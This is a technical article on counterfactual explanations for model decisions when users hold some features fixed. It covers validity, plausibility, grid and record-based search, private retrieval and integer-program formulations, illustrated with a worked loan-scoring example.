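# Counterfactual Explanations with User-Fixed Features: Constrained Search, Validity and Plausibility

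## Counterfactual explanations and what it means to hold a feature fixed

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of an input that receives a different, desired output from the same model. Suppose a bank's model rejects an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, but would have approved them at £45,000 with every other detail unchanged. The application with the higher income is the counterfactual, and comparing it with the real one explains the rejection. The applicant can use this comparison without seeing the model's formula.

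The original input is the case to be explained, described by the current values of features such as income, debt, age and place of birth. An unrestricted search may change any of these features, and the result can be useless to the person who asked. Nobody can change their place of birth, and an applicant who needs £20,000 for a van has no use for advice to borrow less. Many methods therefore let the user choose which features to keep at their current values, and search for changes only among the rest.

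### The basic problem

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave the idea its current form, and the two incomes above are their illustration. On their definition, a counterfactual explanation states that the model returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned another score had those variables differed and all others stayed constant. Many such statements hold for any one decision. The ideal one alters the values as little as possible, which makes finding it an optimisation problem:

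minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

Here x is the original input, x′ the counterfactual, f the model, y′ the desired output and d a measure of distance.

The 2017 algorithm works on a softened version of this. It minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where the first term grows as the model's output moves away from the target, and the number λ sets how heavily that counts against distance. The procedure solves for x′, raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough. Since a search of this kind can settle on a solution that is only locally best, Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points and keep the best result. Altmeyer, van Deursen and Liem (2023), in *Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals*, set the strict version and a penalty version side by side. Gradient descent, which improves a candidate in small steps along the slope of a function,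 can solve the penalty version whenever the model is smooth enough to have a slope. The price is that the desired output becomes one term in a sum. If λ is too small, the cheapest x′ may barely move and leave the decision as it was, so somebody has to check the output at the end.

The search also needs a way to measure distance across features, because a year of employment and a thousand pounds have no common unit. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (the typical gap between a value in the data and the median) and add up the results. A given change therefore adds less to the distance when the feature varies widely in the data. Adding absolute rather than squared changes also tends to leave most features untouched. In their 2017 experiment, a small neural network predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade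 average and entrance-exam score. The search altered the grade average of all five students shown when it used squared distances, but of none when it used absolute distances.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that any scale of this sort is somewhat arbitrary from the applicant's point of view. One lender's data might equate a year in the job with $5,000 of income and a competitor's with $10,000, and the two would then give the same person different advice. The mathematics can't fix this, because a scale that reflects the effort, time or money a change requires has to come from outside the data.

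Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactual explanations to help a person understand a decision, contest it, and obtain a different one in future. They were writing about the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which they held contained no legally binding right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), however, the Court of Justice of the European Union found a genuine right to an explanation of the mechanism behind an automated decision and of its result. The case concerned a customer whom a mobile operator had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that handing over a formula does not satisfy this right, but that it could be enough to tell the person how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result, which is in effect a counterfactual explanation. It left the national court to decide whether that would be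 enough and did not specify which data should vary.

### Properties of a good counterfactual

Validity, the basic requirement, means that the model gives x′ the desired output. Proximity is how small the total change is, and sparsity is how few features change. Plausibility means that x′ resembles cases that occur in the data or could occur in the world. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) say that a loan applicant who follows the advice should end up with a profile like those of people who repaid their loans. Actionability means that the person could carry out the suggested changes.

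A counterfactual can easily have one of these properties without another. Suffian, Alonso-Moral and Bogliolo (2024), in *Introducing User Feedback-based Counterfactual Explanations (UFCE)*, give the example of a counterfactual that gets a loan approved but moves the mortgage outside the range the user had set, so it is valid but not actionable. The difference between actionability and plausibility is subtler. Karimi et al. (2020), in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, describe actionability as a limit on what people can do and plausibility as a requirement that the resulting case be possibly true, believable or realistic. A version of the applicant born in another country is plausible, since such people exist, but it is not actionable because applicants can't change where they were born.

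Recourse is a person's ability to obtain the desired output from a model by changing features they can change. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) argued in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* that machine learning should study recourse formally, partly because transparency does not guarantee it. A model can be simple enough for anyone to read and still leave some applicants with no way to get approved.

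Authors disagree about which properties a counterfactual must have and which are only desirable. Suffian and colleagues call a counterfactual feasible only when it is valid, plausible and actionable. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026) uses the word only for counterfactuals that respect the limits on action and the known causal rules, and does not require plausibility. Comparing "feasibility" figures from different papers therefore requires checking how each paper defines the term.

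### Fixing features, and the reasons for it

Let S be the set of fixed features. The problem gains one condition:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′ and x′_j = x_j for every j in S

Each feature in S must have the same value in the counterfactual as in the original input. The others are free features, which the search may change. A program can store S as a mask, a list with one entry per feature, in which 1 marks a free feature and 0 a fixed one. If S is empty, this is the basic problem. If S contains every feature, the only candidate is the original input, which has already received the unwanted prediction. Adding a feature to S can only remove candidates, so the distance to the nearest counterfactual stays the same or grows, and at some point there may be no counterfactual left. The model's output is then called a fixed prediction, because no permitted change to the input can alter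 it.

The 2017 formulation has no condition of this kind. Wachter and colleagues recognized that a single counterfactual may rest on facts the person cannot alter, so they proposed offering several different ones. Ustun and colleagues objected that the method could still recommend changing an immutable attribute, and wrote the restriction into the problem itself. Their search picks an action, which is a list of changes to add to x, from the set of actions open to that person. A feature is immutable if the only change the set allows for it is zero. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2020) presents DiCE, a program that returns several counterfactuals at once and lets the user list the features that may vary.

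Users fix features for different reasons, but the equation is the same in each case. The feature may be immutable, meaning that nobody can change it. The user may be able to change it but refuse to, like an applicant who will not leave a job near a sick parent. Or the user may want to test the model with the feature held fixed, for example by asking whether any route to approval leaves debt unchanged.

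The reason for fixing a feature matters when the search finds no counterfactual, or only one that requires large changes to other features. An applicant who ruled out changing jobs may reconsider after seeing this result, but no one can reconsider an immutable feature. For a user who is testing the model, an empty result is itself the finding. A system that records only the mask cannot distinguish these cases, so it cannot determine whether to suggest lifting the constraint.

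Some features don't fit neatly into "fixed" or "free". *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) distinguishes immutable variables such as race, actionable ones such as a bank balance, and mutable but non-actionable ones such as credit score. People can't set their own credit score, but it can rise when they pay their debts on time. If the search can change the score, it may produce advice to raise it, which a person can't do directly. Fixing the score may instead produce a counterfactual in which someone cleared their debts and their score never moved. Age can only increase, so a one-way rule describes it correctly, but Altmeyer and colleagues note that one may as well treat it as immutable, since waiting many years for a better outcome is hardly an option.

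### Other constraints

Fixing is the tightest of several restrictions that apply to one feature at a time.

| Constraint | What the counterfactual may contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | only the present value | place of birth |
| One-way change | the present value or anything to one side of it | a doctorate, which a person can gain but not lose |
| Range | any value between two limits | an income of no more than $200,000 |
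| Permitted values | a value from a list | a whole number of credit cards |

The doctorate and credit card examples come from Ustun and colleagues, who want to rule out advice such as going from five cards to half a card. The income limit comes from Mothilal and colleagues. The rows overlap. *ElliCE* (2026) treats one-way change as a special case of a range, and by the same logic a fixed feature is a range of zero width. All of these constraints are separable, meaning that a program can check each feature without looking at the others.

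Linked constraints tie several features together. If a model codes marital status as several yes-or-no columns, exactly one must be yes, so changing one column forces a change in another. Ustun and colleagues also allow a rule that at most one feature within a group may change. Mothilal and colleagues want to exclude a counterfactual in which somebody gains a degree and gets younger. Limits on single features cannot express these constraints. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) points out that changes someone could manage one at a time may be out of reach together. For example, someone might be able to work longer hours or study for a full-time degree, but not both.

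All the constraints so far are hard constraints, which a counterfactual must satisfy. A soft preference only penalizes some changes more than others. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* applies this distinction to individuals, using hard constraints to specify which features a person can change and soft ones to express which of those the person finds easier to act on. Early work mostly used one list of fixed features for everyone, including race and age, which did not account for a particular applicant who cannot move away from a particular town.

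### A loan example

A small invented loan model shows how the pieces fit. With money in thousands of dollars,

score = 0.5 · income − debt + 2 · years in job − 0.5 · loan requested

and the lender approves at a score of 0 or more. One applicant has these values:

| Feature | Value now | Allowed range | Width of range | Effect of one extra unit on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 40 to 60 | 20 | +0.5 |
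| Debt | 20 | 0 to 20 | 20 | −1 |
| Years in job | 2 | 2 to 5 | 3 | +2 |
| Loan requested | 30 | 10 to 30 | 20 | −0.5 |

The score is 20 − 20 + 4 − 15 = −11, and the lender refuses. Each present value is at one end of its range, so income and years in the job can only rise, and debt and the loan can only fall. Any of these changes raises the score.

A candidate's distance from the original is the size of each change divided by the width of that feature's range, summed over the features. Raising income from 40 to 50 adds 10/20, or 0.5, and one more year in the job adds 1/3. Changing only these two features gives a distance of about 0.83 and raises the score by 7 points to −4, so the candidate is still not valid. This measure also treats a year in the job as equal to about $6,700 of extra income. Other ranges would give another rate, which is the complaint of Barocas and colleagues about scales.

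If the applicant needs the full $30,000, the loan requested goes into S. The mask, in the order of the table, is then (1, 1, 1, 0), and every counterfactual must keep the loan at 30. The ranges are separable constraints, and nothing in the example links one feature to another. The ranges also do not guarantee plausibility, since they allow a version of the applicant with no debt and an income still at 40, even if the lender has never had such a customer.

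### What a fixed feature can hide

Now suppose that the lender's model also took off points for age. The applicant cannot change their age, so they fix it. The search then always returns advice about income, debt, employment or the size of the loan, and therefore can never reveal that the model penalises age.

Barocas and colleagues raise this worry about counterfactual explanations in general. Because such explanations favour the features that are easiest to change, they might conceal that a decision depended largely on an immutable characteristic such as race, and might leave people believing that factors under their own control decided the matter. US credit law, by contrast, requires a lender that refuses credit to give its principal reasons, without omitting any of them. A list of principal reasons is closer to a justification of the decision, whereas a counterfactual is closer to guidance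 on getting a different one. A justification may need to mention features that nobody can change, even though they are useless as guidance.

Advice and scrutiny are different purposes, so it makes sense to run the search twice. A run with age fixed gives the applicant something to act on, while a run with age free may show that age mattered. The law-school experiment of 2017 left race free. For the two black students shown, the closest counterfactual changed their race to white as well as raising their exam score, and Wachter and colleagues count this as evidence that the network's treatment of those students depended on race. A search with race fixed would not have produced this evidence. Mothilal and colleagues also found that some of their counterfactuals changed race or gender, and for that reason they recommend the method to model builders and fairness evaluators.

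The reply is right, but two runs can miss a model's use of a protected attribute. The same network scored three white students, and their counterfactuals left race unchanged. An unrestricted search changes age only if that is part of the smallest change that reverses the decision, and a model can penalize age even when the smallest change involves debt instead. Wachter and colleagues say that a counterfactual that leaves a protected attribute unchanged is no evidence that the attribute was irrelevant. A sharper test fixes every feature except age. If a younger version of the same applicant gets the loan, age was enough to decide the case. If the score improves but doesn't cross the threshold, the model penalizes age, but age alone did not decide this case. Detecting that requires access to the score as well as the decision. For systematic bias across many applicants, Wachter and colleagues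 expect large-scale statistical analysis to work better than explanations of single decisions.

Altmeyer and colleagues warn that a free feature may be a proxy for a fixed one, carrying much of the same information. Years in the job, for instance, tend to rise with age, so a search that fixes age can still recommend something that mostly older people have. The researchers change the model instead of the explanation, training it to rely less on features that people cannot alter. When they protected age in this way, the model's measured sensitivity to age fell from 0.20 to zero on a dataset of credit-card defaults, but rose from 0.16 to 0.71 on another credit dataset. Such training may narrow the gap between what a model uses and what an applicant can act on, but the trained model still has to be checked.

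It also matters who chooses S. An applicant who fixes age knows that the explanation gives no information about age, but customers have no reason to ask about age if the lender fixes it for everyone without telling them. They also have no reason to ask about features that the search could have changed but didn't, if the explanation leaves them out. Barocas and colleagues describe a woman who is told to raise her income and lower her debt. She isn't told that her length of employment must not fall, and she changes jobs. In the loan example, changing jobs after two years resets length of employment to zero and takes off 4 points, as many as $8,000 of extra income would add. An explanation should therefore list the features that stayed constant as well as those that changed.

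Lenders have a reason to resist the second run, because someone who can query a model freely, with any mask, may eventually reconstruct it. Barocas and colleagues doubt that firms worried about trade secrets will allow such queries. Under the 2025 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, however, a company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much of it the person may see.

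## Searching a finite list of candidates: grids and stored records

The simplest way to find a counterfactual with fixed features is to list a finite set of candidates, query the model on each one and keep the nearest that gets the desired output. The candidates can be points on a grid of feature values, or records of real people whom the same model has already accepted. Fixed features need little extra work, because candidates that change them are left off the list.

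Grid search runs as follows:

1. Choose a finite set of values for each free feature, including its present value.
2. Give each fixed feature a single value, the one it has now.
3. Form every combination of these values.
4. Query the model on each combination, and discard those that do not get the desired output.
5. Sort the rest by their distance from the original input.
6. Where distances tie, put the candidate with the fewest changes first.

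The method needs only the model's decisions, so it works on any model. Any counterfactual it returns is valid and leaves the fixed features unchanged, but it can be further from the original input than necessary, and the search can take too long to return anything.

### The loan example on a grid

If the grid uses steps of $5,000 for income, debt and the loan, and one year for time in the job, the first three features have five values each and the last has four. This makes 5 × 5 × 5 × 4 = 500 combinations. Fixing debt leaves 100 of them, and fixing both debt and the loan leaves 20.

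| Fixed | Grid points | Approved | Nearest on the grid | Distance | Nearest without a grid | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 500 | 455 | debt 5 | 0.75 | debt 9 | 0.55 |
| debt | 100 | 66 | income 60, loan 25 | 1.25 | income 60, loan 28 | 1.10 |
| debt and loan | 20 | 6 | income 60, years 3 | 1.33 | income 60, years 2.5 | 1.17 |

The applicant is 11 points short. Paying off $5,000 of debt adds 5 points, while raising income or reducing the loan by the same amount adds 2.5. Each of these steps adds 0.25 to the distance. Two debt steps leave the applicant one point short, and a third step in debt, income or the loan closes the gap. The three resulting candidates tie at a distance of 0.75, and the tie-break selects the one that changes only debt. An applicant who needs the full $30,000 can fix the loan and still get this answer, because it doesn't change the loan.

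With debt fixed, four candidates tie at 1.25, ranging from an income of 45 with a loan of 10 to an income of 60 with a loan of 25. Each changes two features, so the tie-break doesn't separate them. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, break ties by taking the candidate that moves the model's score furthest, but here all four end at a score of 1.5. A program that shows only one of them in effect chooses for the applicant between a much smaller loan and a much higher income.

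The last two columns give the best answers when money and time can take any value in their ranges. The gap between these and the grid answers is discretisation error, which arises because the search checks only grid points. Here it is between 0.15 and 0.20. In the first row, the grid answer is to pay off $15,000 of debt when $11,000 would be enough. If the lender counts only whole years, part of the gap in the last row is not an error, because the best answer would then be an income of 58 with three years in the job, at a distance of 1.23.

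Coarse grids work well on the loan model because each feature moves the score in one direction only. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes a case where they work less well. The program, built at Google, can plot a model's score at ten evenly spaced values of one feature while the others stay fixed, which is a grid with one free feature. One neural network, trained on US census data, treated small capital gains, but not zero gains, as a sign of low income. Capital gains in the data run up to 100,000, so the ten points lie about 11,000 apart and skip the small gains unless the user sets a narrower range by hand.

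### How the grid grows

If feature j has n_j values on the grid, then

number of points = product of n_j over all free features j

and fixing a feature divides the total by its n_j. With ten values for each of d features, k of them fixed, the grid has 10^(d−k) points. Each further fixed feature cuts the work by a factor of ten.

Sin and Toutounchian (2025), in *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan*, tried a grid with ten values per feature on synthetic data. With ten features, the grid had ten billion points, and the program stopped with a memory error at 745 GB, the space needed to store ten billion rows of ten 8-byte numbers. A program that generates the points one at a time avoids this and, at a million queries a second, would finish in under three hours. Fixing features makes a larger grid practical to search only if few features remain free. With fifty features there are 10^50 points,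 and fixing half of the features still leaves 10^25, which would take about 300 billion years at the same speed.

Methods that don't search the whole grid gain less from constraints. *GeCo* (Schleich, Geng and colleagues, 2021) evolves a small population of candidates instead. Simple rules, such as a fixed gender and an age that can only rise, improved its speed by 19% on one dataset and 32% on another.

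### Visiting fewer points

With steps of $1,000, the loan grid has 37,044 points. A coarse-to-fine search finds the same answer by checking 1,292. It first checks the 500-point grid, then lays a finer grid over everything within one coarse step of the best point (a debt of 5). The finer grid has 792 points, including the debt of 9. This search can miss a small region of approved points that lies between the coarse points, because the finer grid covers only the area around the best coarse point.

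A program can also sort the candidates by distance before querying the model, because computing distances does not require the model. The first approved candidate is then the nearest approved one on the list, so the search can stop. On the 500-point loan grid this takes at most 17 queries, because 14 candidates are nearer than 0.75 and three at exactly 0.75 change a single feature.

Other searches try candidates with fewer changes first. In *PACE*, Iakovets, Samarathunga and colleagues (2026) explain a model of US incomes with age and sex fixed. Education may move by one level, occupation along a list of plausible career moves, and weekly hours by limited steps. A logic program lists the permitted candidates with one change, and the model checks them. If none flips the prediction, the program allows more changes until one does or the search reaches its limit. This order guarantees that any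 counterfactual found has the fewest changes possible, but not the shortest distance from the original case. Over 1,000 test cases, the counterfactuals changed 1.24 features on average.

The number of feature subsets also grows fast. In 2019, Ramon and colleagues studied a model that predicted a user's gender from the films the user had watched. A counterfactual was a set of films whose removal would change the prediction. Only watched films were free features, and all others stayed at zero. A complete search removes each film in turn, then each pair, then each group of three, and so on. For a user with m films, there are m!/((m − k)! k!) groups of size k. For one user, who had watched 34 films, the search took 117 minutes to establish that six of them had to be removed. For another, with 151 films, it ran out of memory after testing the groups of four, of which there are about 20.8 million.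 There would have been 612 million groups of five.

For their main experiments, Ramon and colleagues capped every search at 30 features and two minutes because, in their experience, searches that take longer than two minutes generally take much longer. Such a cap is sensible, but reaching it does not prove that no counterfactual exists. Even a completed grid search proves this only if the grid includes every value that the free features can take.

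Exhaustive search over subsets is still impractical for large problems. *Explaining Group Recommendations via Counterfactuals* (2026) rejects it for that reason and offers several shortcuts. One slides a window along a ranked list of items until the window contains a counterfactual, then searches exhaustively only within that window. Another adds items until the outcome changes, then removes the unnecessary ones. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that some integer programs also start from discretised features. These programs, however, can rule out whole blocks of combinations at once. Models made of decision trees need no grid because their output is constant within each region defined by the splits. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026) treats the search as a choice among this finite set of regions.

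### Stored records

The What-If Tool can also show the stored record nearest to the original input among those that get a different prediction. For a numeric feature, the distance is the difference between the two values divided by the feature's standard deviation. For a categorical feature such as occupation, the distance between two different values is the probability that two random records share a value. The R package *counterfactuals* (2023) includes the same lookup. The lookup is quick because it needs only one pass over the data, and it returns a case that really occurred.

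The nearest record can differ from the applicant in any feature, however. In a census example from Wexler and colleagues, the nearest person with a high predicted income was slightly younger. To respect fixed features, the lookup has to discard every record that differs from the applicant on any of them. Meel, Dissanayake and colleagues (2024), in *Private Counterfactual Retrieval With Immutable Features*, write this as

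minimise d(x, y_i) over the accepted records y_i that equal x on every feature in S

Suppose the lender in the loan example has three approved customers on file:

| Customer | Income | Debt | Years in job | Loan | Score | Distance from applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 10 | 3 | 30 | 3.5 | 1.08 |
| B | 50 | 20 | 5 | 20 | 5 | 2.00 |
| C | 60 | 20 | 4 | 30 | 3 | 1.67 |

With nothing fixed, the lookup returns A. Fixing debt rules A out, so the lookup returns C, which is nearer than B. If the applicant fixes the loan and years in the job, nobody matches, even though cutting debt to 5 would still get the loan approved. An empty lookup means only that the lender has no such customer on file.

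Schleich and colleagues measured how often this happens. The What-If Tool does not support constraints, so they wrote their own version that does and ran it on US census data. They fixed gender, marital status and native country, and allowed age and education only to rise. This version found no record in 2.1% of cases. One such case was a 49-year-old woman in a service job who worked 16 hours a week. No high earner in the data satisfied the constraints, but they found a counterfactual for her that changed only her capital gains, from 0 to 4,787. On a dataset of credit-card customers, the records the lookup found differed from the original input in about four features on average, compared with 1.3 for GeCo's counterfactuals.

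The failure rate was low because the dataset was large and the constraints were few. Suppose a random accepted record matches the applicant on fixed feature j with probability p_j, and the features are independent. Then M accepted records contain, on average, M times the product of the p_j matches. With 100,000 records and ten equally common values per feature, fixing three features leaves about 100 matches on average, and fixing six leaves 0.1. Fixing more features therefore makes a grid smaller and easier to search, but it can leave a database with no matching records. Correlated features often make matches more common, since people who share one characteristic often share others. Fixing a precise income makes matches rarer, because hardly anyone earns exactly the same amount.

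One remedy is to accept near matches, but then the features are no longer strictly fixed. Another is to borrow a change instead of a whole record. *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (2020) reports that good counterfactuals are rare among stored cases, and adapts the ones that exist. As *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes the method, the program stores pairs of similar cases with opposite outcomes and looks for the pair closest to the applicant. The new counterfactual keeps the applicant's own values where the pair agree, and takes the values from the case with the desired outcome where they differ. The program then runs the model on the new counterfactual to check that it gets the desired outcome.

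This loosens the matching rule. Two stored customers who both owe $8,000 can supply a change for an applicant who owes $20,000 and wants debt held fixed, because the two customers need to match only each other on debt. But the result is a new combination of values, so there is no longer a guarantee that such a person exists.

### Looking up a record without revealing one's own

An ordinary lookup requires applicants to disclose their data, which they may prefer not to do if, for instance, they have a limited number of attempts to apply. A 2024 method by Meel, Dissanayake and colleagues hides the applicant's features, the choice of fixed features and the record found. *What If, But Privately* (Meel, Nomeir and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version.

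The lender keeps copies of its accepted records on three servers that do not communicate. Every feature is a whole number from 0 to R, and all arithmetic is modulo a large prime. The applicant sends server n the vector x + α_n Z instead of x, where α_n is a public number that differs between servers. Z is random and secret, so the vector is pure noise to any one server. Each server computes with the vector it received, adds noise that the servers share, and returns one number per record. The applicant then has three equations in three unknowns for each record, and one of the unknowns is the number they want.

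In the two-phase version, the applicant first sends the list of fixed features and their values, disguised in this way. For each record, the applicant receives its squared difference from the applicant on those features, multiplied by a random non-zero number. If the result is zero, the record matches; otherwise, the applicant learns only that it does not. In the second phase, the applicant obtains the distances of the matching records, picks the nearest and fetches it with a separate private protocol. If no record matches, the procedure ends after the first phase.

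The single-phase version checks the fixed features and measures distance in one step by weighting the squared differences. Differences on free features have weight 1 and differences on fixed features have weight L, where L is larger than any total the unweighted differences could reach. With three features that run from 0 to 3, that total is at most 27, so L can be 28. A record that matches on every fixed feature then has a weighted distance of 27 or less, and any other record has one of 28 or more, so the penalty acts as a hard constraint. For d features and M records, this version sends 6d + 3M numbers, while the two-phase version sends 9d + 9M. The single-phase version also reveals more about the lender's other customers, because the applicant sees the weighted distances of records that do not match.

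In a small test with three records and three features of four values each, the information leaked by the two-phase version fell from 0.94 with no features fixed to 0.42 with one fixed, 0.10 with two and zero with three. Meel and colleagues attribute this to the shrinking number of matches. Of the 63 possible records that differ from the applicant's own, 15 agree with it on one given feature and only 3 on two. Three random records contain 0.7 matches on average with one feature fixed, and 0.14 with two. Less of the lender's data leaks largely because the applicant usually receives no counterfactual.

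The applicant's privacy depends on keeping the queries to each server separate. Anyone who sees the queries to two servers can solve for x, so a lender that controls all three can do so too. The scheme also brings back discretisation error, because it must round features such as income to whole numbers. On wine-quality data, with no features fixed, Meel and colleagues found that coarser rounding more often led to a record that was not the nearest. With fixed features, rounding also affects which records match, because two different incomes that round to the same number become equal.

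### Points on the decision boundary

After their grid failed, Sin and Toutounchian built a list of candidates from pairs of records. They take one record from each class and query the model at the midpoint of the line between them. The result shows which half of the line contains the decision boundary, where the model's output changes, and they repeat the step on that half. Ten halvings locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the line's length. On data with 50 features, a graphics processor produced 100,000 boundary points in 0.9 seconds. The program then deletes every point that breaks the user's constraints, moves the nearest remaining point just across the boundary, and returns it.

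Deleting points works for ranges and one-way rules but poorly for fixed features. Each boundary point blends two other people's records, so its debt will equal the applicant's only by coincidence. Sin and Toutounchian consider an exact match on all categorical features unlikely. When no point survives, their program fixes all the categorical features, lets each continuous feature move by up to 20% of its current value, and returns the point within these limits that is closest to the boundary. They call it a "bounded" counterfactual, but it may not cross the boundary. In the loan example with the loan fixed, these limits allow an income of 48, a debt of 16 and 2.4 years in the job. These values give a score of −2.2, so the lender still refuses.

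On income and heart-disease data with constraints, they report smaller distances than either DiCE or Alibi, another open-source package. These distances measure how far the bounded point still is from the boundary, so they do not show that the method finds nearer valid counterfactuals when features are fixed.

Results from Iakovets and colleagues also suggest that a search that checks the constraints only at the end will discard most of the counterfactuals it finds. In their test, an unconstrained random search flipped the prediction in 78% of cases, but only 2.7% of its counterfactuals met the constraints.

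The boundary method could avoid most of this waste by setting the fixed features first. It would take an accepted record, replace its fixed features with the applicant's values, check that the model still accepts it, and search the line from the modified record to the applicant. Every point on that line has the applicant's values for the fixed features. With debt and the loan fixed, customer C already has the applicant's values for both. The line from C to the applicant crosses the boundary at an income of about 55.7 and 3.6 years in the job, a distance of 1.31, slightly nearer than the best point on the 20-point grid.

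## Exact search with integer programs and logic solvers

Grid search uses the model only to get decisions, so testing one combination reveals nothing about the others. A solver that has the model's formula can calculate the highest score any combination in a group could reach, or the smallest change any of them would require. It can discard the whole group without testing each combination if that score is too low or that change is larger than one already found to work. If the highest score in every group is too low, the solver has proved that no permitted change gets the desired output. The method needs full access to the model, and each type of model needs its own translation into equations or logic.

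### The integer program for a linear model

An integer program is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Ustun and colleagues use one to search for counterfactuals of linear models such as the lender's. Let F be the set of free features, w_j the weight of feature j, a_j the change to that feature, and a_j1, a_j2 and so on the changes that the grid permits. The program minimises the cost subject to four conditions:

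1. cost = sum of c_jk · v_jk over all j in F and all k
2. sum of w_j · a_j over all j in F ≥ −(present score)
3. a_j = sum of a_jk · v_jk over all k, for each j in F
4. u_j + sum of v_jk over all k = 1, for each j in F

Each u_j and v_jk is either 0 or 1. The variable u_j is 1 if feature j stays as it is, and v_jk is 1 if the feature takes the k-th permitted change. Line 4 sets exactly one of these variables to 1 for each feature, and line 3 converts that choice into the amount by which the feature changes. Line 2 requires the changes to add at least as many points as the applicant lacks. Line 1 adds up the costs c_jk, which are computed in advance for each permitted change and can therefore follow any curve, although the program is linear.

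The sums run over free features only, so a fixed feature has no switches and no cost. Its present value still contributes to the present score in line 2.

With debt fixed and the same grid as before, the loan example has these permitted changes:

| Free feature | Permitted changes | Points each adds | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +5, +10, +15, +20 | 2.5, 5, 7.5, 10 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 |
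| Years in job | +1, +2, +3 | 2, 4, 6 | 0.33, 0.67, 1 |
| Loan requested | −5, −10, −15, −20 | 2.5, 5, 7.5, 10 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 |

Writing I, Y and L for the switches of the three features, the program is

minimise 0.25·I1 + 0.5·I2 + 0.75·I3 + I4 + 0.33·Y1 + 0.67·Y2 + Y3 + 0.25·L1 + 0.5·L2 + 0.75·L3 + L4

subject to 2.5·I1 + 5·I2 + 7.5·I3 + 10·I4 + 2·Y1 + 4·Y2 + 6·Y3 + 2.5·L1 + 5·L2 + 7.5·L3 + 10·L4 ≥ 11

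with at most one of these switches on for each feature. Counting the three "no change" switches, there are 14 in all. Freeing debt would add five more. The $20,000 of debt is still in the program, because it is part of the score of −11 that the changes have to make up.

### Ruling out combinations in groups

Solvers usually handle such programs by branch and bound, which first makes the problem much easier by letting the switches take fractional values. In the loan example, each point gained through income or the loan then adds 0.1 to the objective, and each point gained through years in the job adds about 0.17, so the minimum for 11 points is 1.10. Every grid point is also a solution of this relaxed problem, so none can have an objective below 1.10.

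The solver then splits the problem by setting some of the switches, and computes a new bound for each part. Suppose it has already found the candidate with an income of 60 and a loan of 25, at a cost of 1.25. Three more years in the job would supply 6 points and add 1 to the cost, and the other 5 points would add at least 0.50. Every candidate with three more years therefore has a cost of at least 1.50, so the solver discards all 25 of them at once. With two more years the cost is at least 1.37, so it discards another 25. With one more year the bound is 1.23, which is below 1.25, so the solver has to split that part again. Further splits raise the bound to 1.33 with one more year and to 1.25 with none, which proves that 1.25 is the minimum.

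The same reasoning can prove that no counterfactual exists. If the applicant fixes debt, years in the job and the loan, the largest permitted rise in income adds 10 points, one too few. The program has no solution even when the switches can take fractional values, so it has none when they must be 0 or 1.

Ustun and colleagues show that for linear models, even a coarse grid can prove that no counterfactual exists. When each feature varies within its own range, the highest reachable score lies at the ends of the ranges, so a grid that includes both ends of each range has a solution whenever the continuous problem has one. The lowest cost on the grid can still exceed the true minimum, but a finer grid reduces the error. A variant of the program lets real-valued features vary continuously, which gives the exact minimum of 1.10 here, but it works only with linear costs.

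Such a proof depends on the ranges set for the features. An income of 62 would get this applicant approved, but the search excluded it because someone had set the limit at 60. Without limits, anyone can get approved by a linear model if at least one free feature has a non-zero weight, though the change may be absurdly large. Ustun and colleagues therefore recommend loose limits, with a cost function that exposes drastic changes.

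### Costs in percentiles

The two cost functions they propose measure changes in percentiles of the population. Let Q_j(x) be the share of people whose value of feature j is x or less. For auditing a model, they use the largest shift in any feature:

cost = maximum over free features of |Q_j(x_j + a_j) − Q_j(x_j)|

If the lowest possible cost is 0.25, every change that reverses the decision moves some feature by at least 25 percentiles. To use this cost, the program replaces line 1 with one inequality per free feature, which requires the total cost to be at least that feature's shift. A single audit with loose limits also shows the effect of tighter ones. For example, anyone whose lowest cost exceeds 0.5 would have no counterfactual if no feature could move by more than 50 percentiles.

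For advice to individuals, the difficulty of a change is the sum of the absolute values of log[(1 − Q_j(x_j + a_j)) / (1 − Q_j(x_j))] over the free features. The same percentile gain therefore counts for more near the top of a feature's distribution. Moving from the 50th to the 55th percentile of income adds 0.11 to the sum, while moving from the 90th to the 95th adds 0.69.

Percentiles remove the need to choose units, but the problem that Barocas and colleagues identified remains, because one percentile of income counts the same as one percentile of any other feature unless an expert sets different weights.

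### Listing the alternatives

One counterfactual may not suit the applicant, so Ustun and colleagues produce a list, which they call a flipset. The program solves the problem, records the set S of features that changed, adds a constraint that forbids this combination, and solves again. With n free features, the constraint is

sum of u_j over free features not in S + sum of (1 − u_j) over features in S ≤ n − 1

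The left side counts the features that have the same status, changed or unchanged, as in the recorded solution. It equals n only if exactly the same features change. The loop stops when the list is long enough or the program has no solutions left.

With debt fixed, the loan example gives four items. The cheapest changes income and the loan, at 1.25. Three others tie at 1.33:

- an income of 60 and three years in the job
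- a loan of 10 and three years in the job
- three years in the job, with $20,000 of change divided between income and the loan

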